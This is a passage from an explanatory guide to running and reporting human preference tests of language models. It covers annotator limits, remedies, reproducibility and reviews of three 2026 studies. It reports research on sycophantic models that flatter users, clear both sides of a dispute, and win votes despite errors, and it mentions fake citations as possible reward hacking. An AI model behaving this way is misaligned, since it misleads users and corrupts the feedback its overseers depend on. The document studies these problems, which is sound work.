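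In the trial, flattery would probably give B a bigger lead on prompts where users state an opinion or describe their own behaviour than on other prompts. The developer can test for flattery more directly by describing the same dispute to the model twice, once from each person's side. A model that clears both people of blame has probably sided with whoever was asking, so nobody has to decide who was at fault. When Naveed and Fain did this with 1,591 disputes, the unmodified model cleared both people in 24.6%, the objective version in 19.4% and the most flattering version in 62.7%.

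### Work that annotators can't check

Some tasks take more time or knowledge than an annotator has. The passages in the study by Wen and colleagues averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, but the evaluators had only three minutes and used all of it. Each programming problem came with an average of 34 tests, but the students in a pilot typically wrote two or three simple ones.

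Under time pressure, the students largely shared a shortcut rather than judging at random. Their verdicts therefore correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with whether the program passed all the tests (0.49). Whether it passed the two simplest tests predicted their verdicts better, at 0.59.

Asking annotators how sure they are doesn't reliably identify cases where they prefer the worse answer. Training the question-answering model led evaluators to mark more wrong answers as certainly correct. But the payment scheme discouraged them from saying they were unsure, so they might admit doubt more often in a test without that incentive.

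The problem gets worse as models improve, because errors become rarer and less obvious. Suppose checking a response properly takes ten minutes. An annotator will find a serious error about every 50 minutes if one response in five contains one, but will need more than eight hours if only one in 50 does. Few people will keep checking carefully when they find so few errors, and a quick approval will nearly always be right.

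A limit on checking time, like PRIMEAPE's, excludes some of the hard tasks people will buy the model for. If the developer keeps prompts for those tasks, and ordinary annotators disagree with specialists but rarely press "cannot judge", the ordinary annotators don't realise what they are missing.

### Which remedies work

Telling annotators to check facts isn't enough. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study had that instruction and still marked far fewer errors than the researchers did. The developer also has to pay annotators for the time checking takes, and could require a link to a source for every accuracy judgement, including ties.

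Tools help annotators only if they check the right thing. The programming students could run the code, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, but their error rate still rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. A full set of tests written by someone else would have helped annotators more than writing their own.

Citations can mislead in the same way. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that an answer with real sources looks the same as one that only appears sourced until someone checks. Software can check whether a cited article exists, but someone has to read it to see whether it supports the claim.

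People take errors more seriously when they mark them separately. In Hosking and colleagues' study, overall scores followed the marked errors more closely when the same people had looked for errors first. This doesn't help with errors that nobody notices, and the halo effect can lead people to mark errors that aren't there. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in responses written for a different prompt, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false.

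Experts find more errors than crowdworkers, but a developer has to decide beforehand what to do if the experts disagree with users. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability even when A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process, so testers can report something more definite than a feeling that the model is off.

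Warnings seem to be weak protection against flattery. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that a label changed people's opinion of the chatbot without reducing its effect on them. Cheng and colleagues got a similar result when they told some participants that a response came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

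Asking people again later which answer they prefer deserves more study. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who believes B's explanation that dry air makes bread stale may wrap the loaf, put it back in the fridge, find it stale a few days later and no longer prefer B's answer. But many people never find out whether advice was good. If a chatbot persuades someone not to apologise, they won't learn how the apology would have gone.

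*Objective tests* are the best remedy where a right answer exists. Wen and colleagues found that when they trained models on correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Conlon and Schwardmann measured how advice affected decisions with a correct answer, and found that the unmodified chatbot made people more accurate despite its sycophancy. But a program can pass every test and still be impossible to maintain, so someone also has to judge the code.

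### The case for trusting preferences

Much of what people want from a model is a matter of taste. If most users like short sentences and a friendly tone, an expert who prefers formal prose isn't better informed than they are. Experts usually aren't better informed about usefulness either, because users know what they were trying to do and whether the response helped.

The evidence that flattery does harm is also weaker than the complaints about it suggest. In Naveed and Fain's second study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the four versions. A language model graded the finished emails about equally good whichever version had helped. If the blunter assistant is less pleasant and doesn't lead to better emails, users have a good reason to prefer another one. The tasks were easy, though, and a harder one might have shown a difference.

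The claim that flattery distorts people's judgement also needs care. For the imaginary disputes, Cheng and colleagues relied on Reddit users' verdicts about who was in the wrong, which are the opinions of a particular group. For the real disputes, nobody established who was at fault. But the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the two groups' cases should have been about equally strong. The groups still ended up with different beliefs about whether they were right, so the chatbot must have influenced them in a way unrelated to the facts.

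Users' preferences also differ. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* notes that one default personality can't suit all 500 million people who were then using ChatGPT each week. This is a reason to offer a choice of tone but not of facts, because hardly anyone who asks why bread goes stale wants a false explanation.

People's preference for an answer should outweigh its errors only if they know about those errors. Some people may know about a mistake and still genuinely prefer the answer, perhaps because the mistake is trivial. But anyone who would change their mind on learning of the mistake voted for an answer they wrongly believed was correct.

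### What each side would conclude about A and B

In the worked example, someone who trusts preferences would lean towards B. Annotators clearly found B easier to understand and somewhat preferred it overall, though the overall lead could be chance. They saw no difference in accuracy 60% of the time. An accurate explanation is also of little use to a reader who gives up halfway through two dense paragraphs.

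A critic would keep A because it led on accuracy even among annotators who missed many of B's errors, and the errors they missed could not affect the overall vote. Correcting for the missed errors tripled A's lead on accuracy, from 0.10 to 0.30.

The two sides could settle part of this by finding out how people vote once they know about the errors. Suppose the 120 judgements with a missed error divided like the others on the overall question, with 54 for B, 42 for A and 24 ties. The result depends on how many of the 78 that didn't favour A would switch to it:

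| Share switching to A | B better | A better | Tie | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 210 | 120 | +0.10 |
| Half | 243 | 249 | 108 | −0.01 |
| All | 216 | 288 | 96 | −0.12 |

B's lead disappears if about 45% switch. To estimate the actual share, the developer could have experts check every response, then show a random half of a new group of annotators a note listing the errors in both responses. The difference between the two halves' votes would show how much B's popularity depends on people not knowing about its mistakes. The notes might exaggerate that dependence, because people may penalise an error more heavily when someone has pointed it out.

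If annotators still prefer B after seeing the notes, the critic can no longer say that they were misled. The remaining objection is that B's errors could do harm, and how much that matters depends on the product. The developer could reasonably choose B for an assistant that explains why bread goes stale. If the assistant recommends doses of medicine, the developer should keep A and work on making its answers clearer.

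## Reporting a preference test and reading someone else's

Other people can judge the developer's choice between A and B only if they know how the developer ran the trial. "B won 56% of the time" could describe 480 decisive judgements or 48, made by ordinary users or by the engineers who built B.

### What a reader needs

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Who the annotators were, their pay, and any connection with the researchers | The result applies to people like them, and colleagues may guess which model the researchers hope will win. |
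| How the researchers chose the prompts and collected the responses | Prompts chosen for A's failures favour B, and so does keeping the best of several answers from B. |
| The exact wording of each question | "More accurate" can mean fewer errors or more correct facts. |
| The tie buttons and their instructions | A tie rate means little if readers don't know when annotators could call a tie. |
| Numbers of wins, losses and ties | Readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer. |
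| Judgements per annotator and per prompt | Six hundred judgements from 20 people contain less information than 600 from 100 people. |
| The analysis planned in advance | Readers can tell the main result from one that the researchers noticed afterwards. |
| Exclusions, with results before and after | Removing two or three annotators can create or remove a lead. |
| Intervals, and what they allow for | An interval that ignores shared annotators is usually too narrow. |
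| Every judgement, with a code for each annotator | Other people can check the analysis or try a different one. |

The last item needs only a spreadsheet with one row per judgement. A row might record annotator 07, prompt 112, B on the left, B better overall and a tie on accuracy. Without the annotator codes, a reader of the worked example could calculate only the p-value of 0.006, not the more realistic 0.09.

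Readers shouldn't be able to trace the annotator codes to real people. In a group of 20, an exact age and occupation might be enough to identify someone, so it's safer to publish broad categories.

### Datasheets

Belz and Thomson (2025) write in *HEDS 3.0* that papers on language technology normally give very little detail about human evaluations. Many mention only the number of evaluators and the qualities they assessed, then present average ratings.

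HEDS, the Human Evaluation Datasheet, is a standard form for recording these details. It covers the paper, the systems, the outputs and evaluators, the qualities assessed, and ethics. Researchers fill in the qualities section once per quality, so the worked example would need it three times, for overall preference, clarity and accuracy. Earlier versions had one question about the type of evaluator. Version 3.0 has four, which cover whether the evaluators were experts, whether they were paid, whether the authors already knew them, and whether any were authors themselves.

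Researchers can answer most of the form's questions before the study starts. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists 20 questions from the form's first version that they could settle in advance, including the statistical power of the sample and how much freedom evaluators have over when and how fast they work. Belz and Thomson recommend completing the form once the design is final, then changing only what unforeseen events require, such as the number of evaluators. If researchers publish the completed form both before and after these changes, readers can see what changed. Full documentation doesn't ensure that a test is good, but it can help readers identify its flaws.

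### How often results hold up

Researchers who try to repeat a study soon find out what the original report left out. ReproHum, a UK-funded project, organised repeats of published human evaluations of language systems. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight repeats of six original experiments. In five of the eight, every pair of systems came out in the same order as in the original.

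That is a fairly easy standard, because the experiments compared only two to six systems, and with two systems a coin toss would give the right order half the time. The original authors had also agreed to take part and supplied detailed information, so papers whose authors don't help may meet the standard less often.

One of the six experiments compared two systems, as in the worked example. Four evaluators in each study compared summaries by MemSum and NeuSum, giving the better one rank 1 and the other rank 2, or both rank 1 if the summaries were identical. The difference between the average ranks is therefore the net preference. The two ranks add up to 3 for a decisive judgement and 2 for a tie, so the averages also show how common ties were.

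| Study | MemSum's average rank | NeuSum's average rank | Net preference for MemSum | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.38 | 1.57 | +0.19 | 5% |
| First repeat | 1.27 | 1.33 | +0.06 | 40% |
| Second repeat | 1.49 | 1.46 | −0.03 | 5% |

The second repeat reversed the original result, which isn't surprising with four evaluators and a small difference. The tie rates suggest that evaluators in the first repeat also applied the rule for ties differently, even though the project tried to keep the studies alike.

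In the two experiments whose results were not reproduced in their only repeat, evaluators assessed outputs directly instead of comparing them. In one, two people checked scientific definitions for errors. The original evaluators agreed that there were errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions, while the new evaluators found errors in 57%, 51% and 54%. In the other, a system that came first for preserving the meaning of a sentence came last in the repeat.

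Belz and colleagues also looked at 26 sets of results from 2023 to 2025. They measured how much scores varied between each original study and its repeats, on a scale where 0 means identical scores and anything above about 30 is poor. The average was 16.35 for comparisons and 23.06 for direct ratings. Studies with more evaluators tended to give more similar results when repeated. The tasks differed too, so this doesn't prove that comparing systems or adding evaluators reduced the variation.

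Repeating a preference test can change the scores without changing the conclusion. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated a ranking of three explanations for each of 40 inputs. The results differed slightly from the original study's but supported its main conclusions.

### Details that were missing

In these studies, missing details caused delay or guesswork more often than they made a repeat impossible. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) repeated an evaluation of software that detects translation errors. The original paper described the experiment precisely, but the repeat could not have been finished without strong support from the original authors.

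Other gaps affected how results could be compared. One original paper showed its scores only as a bar chart, so the laboratory repeating it had to estimate them by counting pixels. For another, the number of original evaluators is unknown. In some cases the organisers didn't have all the original judgements, so they couldn't check whether old and new evaluators agreed about individual items. Publishing the numbers and judgements with the paper would have avoided all three problems.

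ReproHum first tried to settle every unclear detail of the original experiments, but later gave this up as infeasible. When something remained unclear, the laboratories agreed on a reasonable solution, reasoning that a sound result should hold despite minor differences.

### Reading three tests from 2026

The same list helps with reading other people's tests. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, asked people to compare a small model's responses from before and after further training. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, studied whether models write worse stories when users give their instructions one at a time, and used 30 pairs of stories to check a model judge against human judgments. Sencar and colleagues tested whether expert-curated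 data brought a model closer to a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law.

| | Weng and colleagues | Singh and colleagues | Sencar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Three unpaid non-experts, recruited internally | One per pair | Three senior experts who had led the data curation |
| Prompts | 50 from each of three benchmarks | 30, balanced across six models and six genres | 150, of which each expert wrote 50 |
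| Possible answers | A, B, tie | A or B, clearly or slightly better; tie | A, B, tie, both fail |
| Judgements | 450 | 30 on each of two questions | About 450 for each of three comparisons |
| Wins, losses and ties | Counts for each annotator | Not given | Percentages for each expert |
| Intervals | None | None | For each expert's win rates |
| Agreement between annotators | Not given | Impossible to measure | Given |

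None of the three teams reports having preregistered its analysis, but all three hid which response was which and randomised the order.

Weng and colleagues' three annotators compared the trained model with the original on 150 prompts. They preferred the trained model in 227 judgements and the original in 44, and called 179 ties, for a net preference of 0.41. Each annotator's net preference was between 0.37 and 0.43. By majority vote, the trained model won on 76 prompts, lost on 13 and tied on 61. If we treat the prompts as a random sample and the annotators as fixed, the 95% interval for net preference by majority vote is roughly 0.32 to 0.52.

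Chance in the selection of prompts therefore can't easily explain the lead. These three people clearly preferred the trained model on prompts of this kind, but three people are too few to show what users in general would prefer. Weng and colleagues call the check diagnostic and too small for firm statistical conclusions, and they use it only to see whether human preferences go in the same direction as their automatic scores.

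The most useful addition would be the individual judgements and the responses. Readers could then check how often the annotators agreed, whether the lead held on all three benchmarks, and whether the trained model simply wrote more. The researchers plan to release a lot of other material, but their list doesn't include the human judgements.

A model judge and a human annotator both compared 30 pairs of stories from Singh and colleagues. Both stories in each pair came from the same model, which had received its instructions either all at once or over five to nine turns. The judge and the annotator agreed about which story followed the instructions better on 19 pairs (63.3%, with a 95% interval of about 46–78%), but agreed about which was better written on only 12 (40.0%, with a 95% interval of about 25–58%).

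The researchers conclude that the judge agreed with people more closely on instructions than on quality. The figures support this only weakly, because the comparison used 30 pairs. The paper doesn't report how often each way of giving instructions won, so readers can't tell which one people preferred.

A second annotator for every pair would help most and would require only 30 more readings. Two people might not have agreed much more often than the 40% found for the judge. In a separate study of 50 other pairs, the same researchers had three people score every story, and Krippendorff's alpha for the five aspects of quality ranged from 0.04 to 0.23.

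The paper's main claim about human opinion is based on that larger study, not the 30 pairs. Average structure scores, out of five, were 0.53 points higher when the model had all its instructions at the start, with an interval of 0.31 to 0.74. The interval accounts for variation in the choice of stories but not in the choice of readers.

In the alignment-data study, Sencar and colleagues report 150 assessments per comparison. Each of the three experts made that many, so each comparison has about 450 judgements. One comparison has 448 because one expert's judgements are missing for two prompts, and the paper doesn't explain why. Otherwise the reporting is unusually full, with the complete instructions, each expert's results and the length of the responses.

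The model trained on the experts' example answers won 51.3% of judgements against the baseline and lost 14.4%. All three experts preferred it overall, although their agreement on individual prompts was only 0.18. One expert chose "both fail" in 32.0% of judgements and the other two in 6.0% and 5.3%, although all three had the same written definition.

One expert chose the models trained on the curated data much more often on prompts from their own team than on other prompts. This was probably because those prompts favoured the trained models, not because the expert was biased. In the comparison with the baseline, the other two experts preferred the trained model on the same prompts 94% and 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the first expert.

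The result is good evidence that the curated examples moved the model towards what these experts wanted. Why they preferred its answers is less clear, because those answers averaged 340 words against the baseline's 152. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the preference came from fuller explanations and how much from a liking for longer answers.

Adding the experts' preference data to the training had less effect. The new version won 28.0% of judgements and lost 20.9%, with p = 0.166 after the researchers combined the three judgements on each prompt. They reasonably describe this result as inconclusive. They also used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A test for a difference in either direction would give a p-value of about 0.33.

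Assessment by experts from the same field who hadn't worked on the data would strengthen this study most, because it could show whether the preference extends beyond the project. The assessors had shaped the framework and supervised the training answers, so they might have recognised their own way of arguing even without model names. The researchers have promised to release the individual judgements, which should let readers check the p-values.

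### A model report

Suppose that the annotators in the worked example were users of the product, that the developer sampled the prompts from its logs, and that it excluded nobody. The trial showed neither that B is better overall nor that the models are equal, so the report should claim neither. It could read:

> Twenty users compared one response from model A with one from model B for each of 200 prompts sampled from product logs, without knowing which model wrote which. Each user judged 30 pairs, and each pair went to three users. Overall, they preferred B 270 times and A 210 times, and called 120 ties. Net preference for B was 0.10 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.22, allowing for repeated judgements by the same user and on the same prompt), which is consistent with anything from a slight preference for A to a substantial one for B. Users judged B clearer (0.20; 0.09 to 0.31) and A more accurate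 (−0.10; −0.18 to −0.02). An expert checked 60 of the ties on accuracy and found that in 20 of them only B's response had serious errors. The analysis includes all 20 users. The appendix contains all instructions, the analysis plan and anonymous judgements.
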